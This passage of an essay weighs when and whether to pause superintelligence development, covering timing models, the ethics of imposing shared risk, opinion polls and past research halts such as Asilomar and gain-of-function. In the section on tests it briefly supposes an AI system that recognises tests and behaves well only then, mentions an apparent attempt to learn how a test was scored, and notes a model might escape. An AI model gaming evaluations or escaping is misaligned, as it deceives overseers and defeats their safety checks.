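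But this advice is dangerous if the pause never happens. A developer under pressure from rivals might launch as soon as the system works. People would then have only a 50% chance if the system existed today, compared with 61% if it arrived in five years, because there would be less time for safety research. On these figures, going faster is better only if the later pause has at least about a two-in-three chance of happening. Bostrom notes that it is unclear which company is ahead, and that its lead is only a few months. His advice to go faster is therefore much easier to follow than his advice to pause, which supports Häggström's complaint that the paper is in effect an argument for acceleration.

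Nobody has observed the windfall either, though it is plausible because engineers usually learn more from a real machine than from a design. But a very capable system might be better at hiding its faults, and researchers would then learn less from access to it than they expected. In the example, if progress fell to 0.02 after the system was built, there would be no reason to pause.

Another problem with a late pause is that it stops *step hazard*, the danger of training a stronger model, but not *state hazard*, the danger of having a model of a given strength in the world. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) takes this distinction from Bostrom's earlier work. While researchers are still studying a dangerous system, someone may steal it or it may escape. Bostrom also expects that the world could become more dangerous around that time, for instance if weaker AI helps people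 make biological weapons, and he gives this as a reason to keep the pause short.

Gan considers doing much of the safety work first. His scenario uses judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that puts the chance of losing control of AI at 75% if development runs at full speed for 18 months. In one plan, a company devotes all its computing power to safety research, then follows its original development path. Because its stock of chips doubles every six months, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power, rather than half, to keep up the original pace, and can put the rest into safety.

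Gan asks whether such a company could keep two promises at once, to hold the risk near 1% a month and to delay no stage of development by more than a year. No plan can keep both unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. One version of the plan lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8% even when safety research is only just productive enough for that version to work, and the company's customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These figures depend on forecasters' guesses, including one for how productive safety research is.

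Gan and Bostrom disagree about timing partly because they make different assumptions about how well safety lessons from today's models will apply to much stronger ones. If the lessons still apply, early safety work protects every later stage. If they don't, it is better to save the effort until the stronger models exist. Gan finds that his guarantees are harder to secure when early research is less productive or its results go out of date, but a late pause can't undo a risk that people have already run.

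### Tests, and whether anyone heeds them

Nobody will know the exact risk when the first superintelligence is ready. Bostrom's last model therefore replaces a fixed launch date with a rule for responding to tests. At the start, the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. Researchers test the system whenever their work has removed another fifth of the remaining risk. It fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

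Leaving aside the progress between tests, even one such test lowers the average estimate from 50% to about 20% if the system passes, and raises it to about 80% if it fails. Developers can then launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, which no fixed delay allows. In most of Bostrom's cases, the best policy has a short expected delay, and a launch typically follows within a year or two if the system wasn't very dangerous to begin with.

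The tests are better at catching very dangerous systems than moderately dangerous ones. A system with an 80% risk has about one chance in 3,000 of passing five tests in a row, but a system with a 20% risk would pass all five about a third of the time. Five passes are therefore strong evidence against the worst case but only weak evidence that the system is safe enough to launch.

This also assumes that developers count every result. If a company keeps testing a system with an 80% risk and launches it after the first pass, the company has a 67% chance of getting that pass within five attempts. The tests may also be misleading. If a system can recognise a test and behave well only then, five passes may provide no more information than one. The Hugging Face attack, apparently an attempt to learn how a test was scored, makes this a practical worry.

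Bostrom acknowledges that testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. The pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 show that developers sometimes stop after bad news, but the pressure to continue will be stronger when a rival is about to launch a superintelligence. A failed test is most likely to stop a launch if the company agreed beforehand on what would count as failure and someone without a stake in the launch can enforce the agreement.

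### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. For example, if a pause comes too early, nothing dangerous happens and researchers learn little, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Unheeded warnings can have a similar effect, because the people who gave them lose credibility if no catastrophe follows.

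A pause may also move the research instead of stopping it. Work could go to countries that refuse to take part or to companies that care less about safety. If a government exempts national security, the armed forces may take over the most advanced projects, with more emphasis on weapons and less public scrutiny. Under an international agreement, each country has a reason to cheat while the others comply, and accusations of cheating could themselves lead to conflict. In all these cases, the pause still has most of its disadvantages, while the danger continues and is harder to observe.

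Computing power can also accumulate during a pause. If companies keep buying chips and improving algorithms, they may make a sudden leap when the pause ends. At Gan's rate of growth, a two-year pause would leave them with 16 times as much computing power. Society would have had no chance to adjust to the intermediate models, and the jump could be riskier than steady progress. The danger comes mainly from letting companies use all the extra computing power at once to build stronger models. If the rules instead keep development at its old pace and direct the surplus to safety research, as in Gan's plan, the extra chips can make the restart safer.

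A temporary pause may become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom compares this to someone who means to go swimming but keeps putting off getting into the cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, waiting a little longer may seem sensible, especially if the people in charge are neither old nor ill. A strict global ban would be the most likely to last, because research could not continue anywhere, and he fears that the system enforcing it could become totalitarian.

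Protecting against one of these failures can make another more likely. A pause is least likely to become permanent if the leading company uses up its lead on extra precautions, because the pause ends when a rival catches up. But that may be too soon. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project puts the leading country's advantage at four to eight months, and estimates that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A government moratorium can last longer, but it involves more bureaucracy and a greater risk of military exemptions. An international ban can close those gaps, but it is the hardest to lift. If the safety windfall is real, even a short lead could be valuable, because most of the risk reduction in the worked example came in the first six months.

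### What a well-designed pause needs

An event is a better trigger for a pause than a date, because nobody knows when a dangerous capability will arrive. The event could be a model that can do most AI research without help, or one that fails a safety test. The event has to come early enough, because a late pause can't undo earlier risks. Companies and governments should also agree on the trigger before they know whose product it will delay.

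A pause also needs a programme of safety research. Gan compares a pause in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers with one in which they switch the computing power they were using to build stronger models to safety research. In the first, existing models remain dangerous and nobody uses the time to make later ones safer. A pause with no research programme has a *k* close to zero, and in the simple model its best length is zero.

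A pause also needs a test for ending it. Demanding proof of safety would turn the pause into a halt, but an automatic restart after six months would happen even if the results were bad. One solution is to require a set number of passes on independent tests, and to set a date by which an outside body must either end the pause or publish its reasons for extending it. The rules could also limit how fast companies may scale up afterwards, to prevent a sudden leap. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) supports limits that change as people learn. According to Gan's summary, it shows that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, however people learn about the dangers.

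Each side must also be able to verify that the others are complying. A ban on all training is the easiest to verify, because large computing centres are hard to hide and inspectors can check that they are idle. Verification is harder if companies may use the same chips for safety research, because inspectors then have to distinguish it from work that makes models more capable. A cap on monthly risk is harder still to verify, because outside assessors would have to estimate the risk itself. The easiest pause to verify therefore also leaves the least room for making AI safer. Governments that don't trust each other might have to shut down their largest centres and confine safety research to a few smaller ones that inspectors can visit.

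## Asking who may impose the risk

Suppose the expected benefits of launching a superintelligence outweigh the risk, and waiting longer would gain nothing. It still isn't obvious that the company building it may go ahead. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the surgeon is sure the operation would double the patient's life expectancy. When Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery, the patient is all of humanity, and nobody has asked most people for their consent.

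### The separateness of persons

People often accept a loss now for a larger gain later, as when someone has a tooth pulled to avoid months of pain. The greatest-good standard allows society to make the same trade when the loss and the gain fall on different people. Suppose a factory makes a medicine that saves 1,000 strangers, while its fumes kill 100 neighbours. The factory saves 900 more lives than it takes, but the neighbours who die get nothing in return. The philosopher John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Robert Nozick made the same objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that society consists only of different people, each with one life, and that no larger social being suffers the loss and enjoys the gain.

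The objection is weaker when the people who bear a risk also stand to gain from it. In the simplest of Bostrom's models, which gave the break-even risk of 97%, everyone faces the same chance of dying immediately and the same chance of a very long life. Each person's risk is then weighed against that same person's possible gain, as in surgery. But real people would not all face the same gamble, and nobody could opt out of an AI catastrophe the way a patient can refuse surgery.

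### If every risk needs consent

Nozick saw that a rule against putting anyone's life at risk without their consent would forbid far too much. Every driver slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it, and antibiotics breed resistant bacteria that can infect people who never took them. Among 8 billion people, someone will always refuse, so requiring everyone's consent would forbid launching superintelligence. It might also forbid a halt, because some patients would refuse to risk dying while they wait.

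Nozick thought that society could forbid some risky acts if it compensated the people whom the ban put at a disadvantage, such as a person with epilepsy who is not allowed to drive. AI companies could claim compensation for a halt on this basis, but their claim is weaker than the driver's because training frontier models is not a normal part of daily life.

Others keep the right but allow exceptions. David McCarthy argued in 1997 that people have a right not to have others impose risks of harm on them, but that infringing this right is sometimes permissible. Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can pass this test because most people who face the danger from cars also benefit from them. It is less clear that AI passes, because a few companies create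 a risk that everyone shares, and nothing guarantees that a farmer in Malawi would get any cures AI helps produce.

### Two versions of contractualism

*Contractualism*, which T. M. Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is a way to judge risks without adding up benefits or giving everyone a veto. An act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To find those principles, contractualists compare the strongest complaint that any one person would have against each option, and they do not combine many people's small complaints into a large one.

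Contractualists disagree about whether to consider people's complaints before or after the outcome is known. Suppose a disease will blind 1 million children in one eye. A vaccine would prevent this but kill about ten of them, and nobody can tell which ten. *Ex ante* contractualists look at each child's prospects beforehand. It is reasonable to accept a one-in-100,000 chance of death to avoid going blind in one eye, so no child has a strong complaint and the vaccine is permissible. *Ex post* contractualists look at how the children's lives will turn out. About ten will die, and each has a much stronger complaint than a child who goes blind in one eye, so the vaccine is wrong.

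Frick (2015) defended the ex ante version of contractualism in *Contractualism and social risk*. This version permits driving and most medicine, and it could also permit a gamble with superintelligence if everyone's own prospects improved. When everyone has the same prospects, it gives the same answer as an expected-value calculation for one person, so it adds protection only for people whose prospects are worse than average.

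The ex ante version has awkward results. If a cheap test could identify the ten children, running it would make the vaccine impermissible, so the vaccine's permissibility seems to depend on whether doctors choose to remain ignorant. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* objects that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices deserve compensation, since the victims' prospects were good when they took the risk. For most technologies, a society could add a compensation scheme, but extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive the money.

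Ex post contractualists would consider the complaint of someone the AI had killed. Her earlier chance of a longer life would not weaken that complaint, because she did not live longer. They would therefore judge it wrong to launch the AI unless someone had an equally strong complaint against not launching it.

Extinction is a strange case for this version, because either everyone dies or nobody does. If ex post contractualists ignore how unlikely a death is, they have to forbid almost everything. If they discount a complaint by the probability that anyone will have it, they must treat a 5% risk of extinction as less serious than a vaccine that is certain to kill ten children, since no single victim of extinction loses more than one of those children does. That conclusion is hard to believe. Comparing complaints one at a time prevents an individual's complaint from being outweighed by numbers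 alone, but it also ignores how much worse it is for everyone to die.

### The young and the old

People's prospects differ most by age. Suppose a 20-year-old has 60 years left and an 80-year-old has eight. If superintelligence would give each of them five more years but has a 10% chance of killing everyone, launching it changes their life expectancy as follows:

- 20-year-old: 0.9 × 65 = 58.5 years, a loss of 1.5
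- 80-year-old: 0.9 × 13 = 11.7 years, a gain of 3.7.

The launch fails the ex ante test because the 20-year-old can complain that it shortens her expected life. The table shows the highest risk each person could accept without losing expected years of life, or discounted years in the last row.

| Life after a successful launch | 20-year-old | 80-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| 5 more years | 7.7% | 38% |
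| 20 more years | 25% | 71% |
| 1,400 years in total | 96% | 99.4% |
| 1,400 years in total, with a 3% discount rate | 34% | 80% |

If superintelligence would cure ageing, both the young and the old would gain from a launch at any of the median risk estimates. If it would bring only modest medical progress, a 10% risk would be too high for the young. Young people who are poor or ill may have more to gain, so the people most likely to object are young, healthy and financially secure.

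The table compares launching now with never launching. If waiting is possible, young and old people disagree about timing even when both would gain from a launch. In the previous section's timing model, with an initial risk of 50% and safety progress (*k*) of 0.1, a launch after 12.5 years is best for the 20-year-old and an immediate launch is best for the 80-year-old, so no date is best for both. Waiting 12.5 years raises the young person's chance of living to see a success from 50% to 70%, but lowers the old person's from 50% to 18%. Whether a launch "improves everyone's prospects" therefore depends on the alternative, because an immediate launch may be better for the young than no superintelligence but is worse for them than a delayed launch.

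John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, discusses a similar conflict in public health between saving more people and saving those most at risk. He finds that ex ante contractualism fits our intuitions in many of these cases but may not be a complete ethics of risk. The choice about AI supports his caution, because someone will have a complaint whatever date we choose, and we still need a way to decide whose complaint is stronger.

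### Whether the worst-off should come first

One way to decide is to give extra weight to the interests of people who are badly off, a view called *prioritarianism*. Bostrom argues that this view favours moving quickly, because people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from a success, and the old and sick may die before the odds improve.

Suppose there are three 20-year-olds for every 80-year-old in the example with five extra years. Adding up the changes gives 3.7 − (3 × 1.5) = −0.8 years, so the launch does more harm than good. If the 80-year-old's gain counts double because she is worse off, the result becomes 7.4 − 4.5 = +2.9, and the launch is justified.

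This argument requires a view of who is worse off. Bostrom considers whether the young are worse off because they have had less life so far. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die of a genetic condition at 30, and one dose of a drug that would let either of them live to 50. The 10-year-old does not seem to have a stronger claim to it, so Bostrom rejects this measure. He prefers to compare people's total lifespans. In rich countries, people who are now about 80 can expect the shortest lives overall, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most people ever will. This measure again gives more weight to the old and favours speed, although Bostrom is less sure about poor countries, where many children die young.

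The "full cup" view, as he calls it, reverses the argument. It holds that dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little, just as pouring more water into a full cup achieves nothing. In the example, the 80-year-old has almost nothing to gain or lose. Each 20-year-old faces a 10% chance of losing the 50 years before she turns 70, an expected loss of five years, while the extra years that AI offers come too late to count. On this view, the launch is clearly wrong, and the young also deserve priority because they have not yet had their 70 years.

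Bostrom rejects the full-cup view because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. Someone restored to youthful health at 80 could have as much to live for as anyone else. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives and a reason to reject a strict cut-off at 70, but it doesn't show that an 80-year-old's claim to another century is as strong as a child's claim to reach adulthood.

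The priority argument for speed has two other weaknesses. First, poor people often cannot get existing treatments, so they may be the last to benefit from new ones. Second, Bostrom identifies the worst-off by how people would fare without superintelligence. But if the launch fails, the worst-off will be the small children it kills, because they will have had the shortest lives. A prioritarian who gives extra weight to those children has a reason to wait.

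### Whether blocking a cure harms the patient

The 80-year-old might agree with Andreessen that blocking a cure is a form of murder. Most people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. If they are right, it matters whether a halt harms patients or only withholds a benefit from them.

Supporters of faster progress point out that a halt is more than a failure to help. A man who holds a gun to a surgeon's head to stop her from operating harms the patient. A government that uses force to stop researchers from finding a cure seems to harm patients in the same way. It would be different if the researchers simply lost interest, because then nobody would be stopping them.

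Supporters of a halt reply that patients have no right to discoveries nobody has made. A cancer patient can sue the factory whose chemicals caused her tumour, but she can't sue a scientist who retired a year before he would have found the cure, or an agency that refused him a grant. If she died, most people would attribute her death to the disease rather than to the scientist or the agency. The legal comparison gives the reply some support, but it doesn't settle the moral question, because courts also limit who can sue for practical reasons.

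The surgeon example also leaves out the danger to other people. Suppose an ambulance driver tries to speed through a crowded market, a police officer stops him, and the patient dies on the way to hospital. The officer used force to block a rescue, but the patient had no right to be rescued by a method that endangered the shoppers. A halt resembles the officer's decision if AI research seriously threatens everyone, but is more like the gunman's if the danger is negligible. The distinction between doing and allowing harm therefore cannot settle whether a halt is justified without a judgement about the risk.

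The distinction can still change how much risk is acceptable. In the worked example of AI medicine, one year of delay leads to 3.1 million deaths, or about one person in 2,600. If all deaths count equally and everything else is ignored, a company should accept the delay when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in 2,600. If a death the company causes counts ten times as much as one it fails to prevent, the threshold falls to one in 26,000.

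The distinction between doing harm and allowing it is less clear for a government. If it permits a launch that kills people, the company does the killing and the government only allows it, while a ban, as Steel noted, is the government's own act. But a large part of a government's job is to protect people from dangers that others impose on them, so it can't excuse itself by saying that it only allowed the harm.

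### What consent for humanity would require

A patient's consent to surgery counts only if she understands the risks, is free to refuse, and can change her mind before the operation. Humanity could meet similar conditions only through institutions. The public would need access to what companies know about their models, a real option to refuse, and someone able to enforce that refusal. It would also need to be able to withdraw permission for as long as the technology can still be stopped.

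Deciding who should be included is harder. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous vote in the United States could not give consent for everyone else. Children have the most years to lose but cannot vote, and people not yet born cannot take part at all. A treaty between democracies would include more people than a decision by one company's board, but would still leave many out.

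### What the polls show

No country has voted on whether to accept the risk of superintelligence, so opinion polls are the nearest substitute. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks down the answers and discloses that the institute donates to Transformer's publisher. The institute also organised the 2025 statement on superintelligence, which made strong public support a condition for lifting the proposed ban.

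Three more polls came out in September 2026, amid public warnings from AI researchers. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) covers one that the research firm Public First conducted for Politico. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* covers one by Data for Progress about a bill in Congress. The third is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic news report, gives the Quinnipiac results for all four options.

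| Poll | People asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults | Whether anyone should develop superhuman AI | 30% never, 34% only once it is confirmed safe and controllable |
| Public First | 2,064 adults, online | Pause AI development or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Data for Progress | More than 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
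| Quinnipiac | Adults nationwide | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep the pace, 5% speed up |

In the three 2026 polls, support for stopping ranges from 30% to 68%, largely because the polls offered different options. Data for Progress got 68% by asking about a temporary pause and a permanent ban together, so we can't tell which one people supported. Quinnipiac got 30% after offering a slowdown as an alternative. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. When the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies, mandatory safety standards beat every alternative.

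The evidence for discontent with the current pace is much more consistent. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a survey of 2,140 adults with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, who currently decide how much risk to impose.

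Age differences in the polls fit the idea that the young have more to lose. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that people under 30 expressed more concern than people aged 60 or over in the AP-NORC survey. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 65% of people under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 or over, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. This is weak evidence, though, because young people may be worrying about jobs rather than extinction. Only 33% of all respondents saw a high risk of human extinction, while 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs.

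None of the questions in the table mentioned how many patients might die during a delay or asked what risk people would accept for a cure. Häggström's guess that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse is therefore untested. Many people also seem to doubt that their refusal would matter. In its analysis of the 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that very few respondents believed superhuman AI would never be developed. People who put up with a risk because it seems inevitable have not freely consented to it.

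Elections are better evidence than polls because voters make actual decisions. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, notes that 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry in November 2026, and argues that voters want a pause on AI itself. Krueger campaigns for such a pause. The measures don't establish that voters want one, because a person can vote against a data centre over electricity bills and still want better AI.

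How much a majority's view matters depends on the moral theory. Under the greatest-good standard, public opinion is evidence of what people want, but a large enough expected benefit can override it. People who think fair democratic procedures make a shared risk legitimate would accept a vote after open debate, at least for the country that held it. Contractualists would still ask whether anyone on the losing side had a complaint strong enough to reject the result, and being outvoted does not weaken a dying patient's complaint. If each person has a right against such risks, a majority cannot waive that right for everyone else.

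Under theories that require public permission to impose a risk, AI companies lack permission for their current pace, since only 19% of people in the Quinnipiac poll wanted them to maintain it or go faster. Most of the others preferred slowing down to stopping, so the poll doesn't show a mandate for a halt either.

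## Comparing earlier halts of research

Scientists and governments have sometimes stopped research over harms that nobody had observed. These cases are better evidence than polls of which halts last and what downsides they have, because polls record what people say about a halt before anyone has tried it.

### Recombinant DNA

In June 1971 Robert Pollack, an instructor at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, learned that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from the virus SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 causes cancer in hamster cells and *E. coli* grows in the human gut, so Pollack feared the experiment might give people cancer. According to *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022), he and a colleague drafted a public warning but never sent it. Berg postponed the work anyway, because he could not be certain his staff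 were safe.

By the summer of 1973 other researchers had made *E. coli* resistant to an antibiotic by inserting recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They feared that the altered bacteria would spread and perhaps cause cancer, but admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. The deferral was to last until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading.

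Every laboratory complied with the July 1974 call for a voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to resume. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, report that the scientists decided, though not unanimously, that most of the work should go ahead behind barriers matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. They also decided that researchers should still defer a few kinds of experiment, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

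The restart was easier because researchers could breed weakened bacteria that would hardly survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar advice into guidelines in July 1976, and for some experiments it required strains of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive in the environment. The NIH paid for most of the research, so it could enforce its rules by withholding money. American politicians also proposed laws, but none passed.

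Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH relaxed its rules. The moratorium therefore probably prevented no disaster. It also did little harm. The National Library of Medicine thinks it slowed progress only briefly and that the shared rules helped the field afterwards, partly by calming the public. The first medicine from the technique, human insulin, won American approval in 1982. Even if the moratorium delayed it by the full seven months, most diabetics could use animal insulin in the meantime.

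Nobody knew in 1974 that the danger was small, so the outcome doesn't make the decision to halt research a mistake. It was worth delaying the work for seven months to find out how dangerous it was.

### Gain-of-function research on viruses

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Experiments that give a virus a new or stronger ability are called gain-of-function research. Supporters of this research hope to learn which natural mutations to watch for and to prepare vaccines. Critics feared that an altered virus would escape and start a pandemic.

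Flu researchers voluntarily paused work on enhanced viruses for about a year from January 2012. The American government acted after a run of accidents in its own laboratories in 2014. Staff mishandled live anthrax, contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1, and found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. None of these accidents involved an enhanced virus, but they made the escape of one seem more plausible.

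In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause stopped 21 projects, but officials later exempted ten. Five of the ten concerned MERS, a deadly respiratory disease. Some of that work aimed to adapt the virus to mice so that scientists could test treatments, the kind of research a halt should allow.

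The US pause on funding risky virus experiments lasted 38 months. It ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a procedure for reviewing such experiments before funding them. By then, nobody had established how likely a virus was to escape. Some studies of dangerous viruses were delayed or never took place, and it is unknown whether the pause prevented an outbreak.

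The dispute resumed after the Covid-19 pandemic, whose origin remains contested. In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in countries such as China and suspended it elsewhere until the White House science office wrote a new policy. The office missed its 120-day deadline in September 2025. A suspension that lasts until officials finish a document can outlast its purpose, because its end does not depend on anyone learning more about the risk.

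### Mirror life

The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. All known organisms build proteins from "left-handed" components and DNA from "right-handed" ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but a few scientists had the long-term goal of doing so, partly because such cells might make mirror molecules for use as medicines, according to Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat*.

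In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, which some of them had hoped to make themselves. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024) argues that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules and might fail to notice the reversed molecules of mirror bacteria. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria. In the worst case, mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

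There is some direct evidence for parts of this mechanism. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted breakdown and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, so a mirror version should too. The rest is inference, and Adamala and colleagues call their analysis uncertain, though most of them began as sceptics.

The proposed halt on mirror-life research would forbid creating mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that the danger is not extraordinary. It would also forbid making a few components that come close to a whole organism, such as a complete mirror genome. Research on individual mirror molecules could continue without new restrictions. Chemists can already make such molecules without mirror cells, so the halt would give up few benefits.

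The solution that reopened recombinant DNA research would not work for mirror bacteria. Scientists could make them depend on a nutrient that exists only in the laboratory, but someone who obtained them could remove that safeguard fairly easily. Drugs and resistant crops could protect only some places and species. However, researchers can learn about the danger without building a mirror bacterium, by studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules.

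The warning is not itself binding. Its signatories planned meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore to test their findings and discuss prevention, according to *Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024). They had estimated that the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away, so in 2026 the recommendation was still a precaution against something nobody could yet do. Compliance is therefore easy for now and provides little evidence of whether a ban would hold once someone could break it.

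### Golden Rice and the price of waiting

The best-documented claim that precaution has caused deaths concerns Golden Rice, which has two added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of going blind. Scientists had a prototype of the rice in 1999. Opponents of genetically modified crops feared it would harm health and the environment, and suspected it would make it easier to introduce other modified crops. Governments required lengthy safety approvals.

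Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated the harm to health in India from delaying Golden Rice. They measured it in disability-adjusted life years, which combine years lost to early death with years lived in poor health, so their figures are not counts of deaths. India lost about 2.3 million of these life years annually to vitamin A deficiency. Under a pessimistic forecast from earlier research, Golden Rice would save about 204,000 of them a year, or 9%. With later years discounted at 3%, introducing the rice in 2002 would have saved 5.567 million life years in total, compared with 4.142 million if it were introduced in 2012. The difference is about 1.4 million life years, or 2 million without discounting.

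They also asked how much harm the Indian government must have expected from the rice for the delay to make sense. Their model uses the option value of waiting and assumes that the government expected to learn within about ten years whether its fears were justified, with an even chance that they were not. The rice was worth $2.76 billion to India after the expense of introducing it. For waiting to be the better choice, the expected harm had to be at least

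$2.76 billion × (0.02955 + 0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.02955 + 0.1) ≈ $1.7 billion,

where 0.02955 is the discount rate and 0.1 is the yearly rate at which the answer might arrive. Less than the full benefit is enough, because a government that waits may still get most of it later. Wesseler and Zilberman call this sum a measure of the opposition's economic power, but it is an inference from the delay itself. If the rice was late for some other reason, the model would count that as opposition too.

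The date of 2002 is therefore the weakest assumption. The Golden Rice prototype contained 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, and later versions have contained up to 35. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that breeders had not yet produced varieties that yielded well enough for farmers, so protesters could not be the main cause of the delay. Greenpeace objected that vitamin supplements and fortified food would solve vitamin A deficiency without the rice. Lomborg replied in *A Golden Rice Opportunity* (2013) that supplements cost $4,300 and fortification $2,700 for each life saved in India, and that the rice would be cheaper. Even so, funding those programmes could have saved some of the same children.

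In *Golden rice no progress to be seen do we still need it*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) answered criticisms of their estimate and kept their main conclusion, that misguided regulation had caused the loss of millions of healthy life years. Others have used the estimate to assign blame, including Scientific American's opinion piece *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems*, which attributes 1.4 million lost life years to opposition. The figure is reasonable as the loss from ten years without a working Golden Rice, but it is not good evidence that campaigners caused the whole loss. The Philippines approved commercial planting in 2021 and a court revoked the approval in 2024, so the dispute continued after the decade that the estimate covers.

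### How often precaution is a false alarm

Whether Golden Rice is a typical case or an exception depends on how often regulators overreact. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner (2013) examined 88 alleged cases of needless regulation and judged that only four were genuine.

The most harmful of these false alarms was in 1976, when an outbreak of swine flu among American soldiers led the government to vaccinate 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. Between 200 and 400 of them, or one in every 100,000 to 200,000, developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis. Fewer than 40 cases would be normal in a group that size. The other false alarms were American warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, a long refusal to approve irradiated food, and extra planting of maize against a crop disease that did less damage than expected.

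Four in 88 is under 5%, but it isn't the error rate of precautionary regulation. The list came from interviews and searches for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and a few critics of regulation supplied most of the cases. It is a sample of complaints, and some were careless, such as those calling acid rain and damage to the ozone layer false alarms, so it's no surprise that many failed. To find the error rate, someone would have to check how many of a random sample of precautionary measures were unnecessary. The list also leaves out the recombinant DNA guidelines, which are among the best-known precautions against a danger that turned out to be minimal.

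The definition lowers the count further, because a case qualifies only if regulators acted and scientists are now at least 67% confident that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. About a third of the 88 cases, including genetically modified organisms, failed because the evidence was still disputed. Wesseler and Zilberman, however, cite reviews that found no support for the claim that genetically modified crops harm human health. The same policy can therefore be a costly mistake in one study and an open question in the other.

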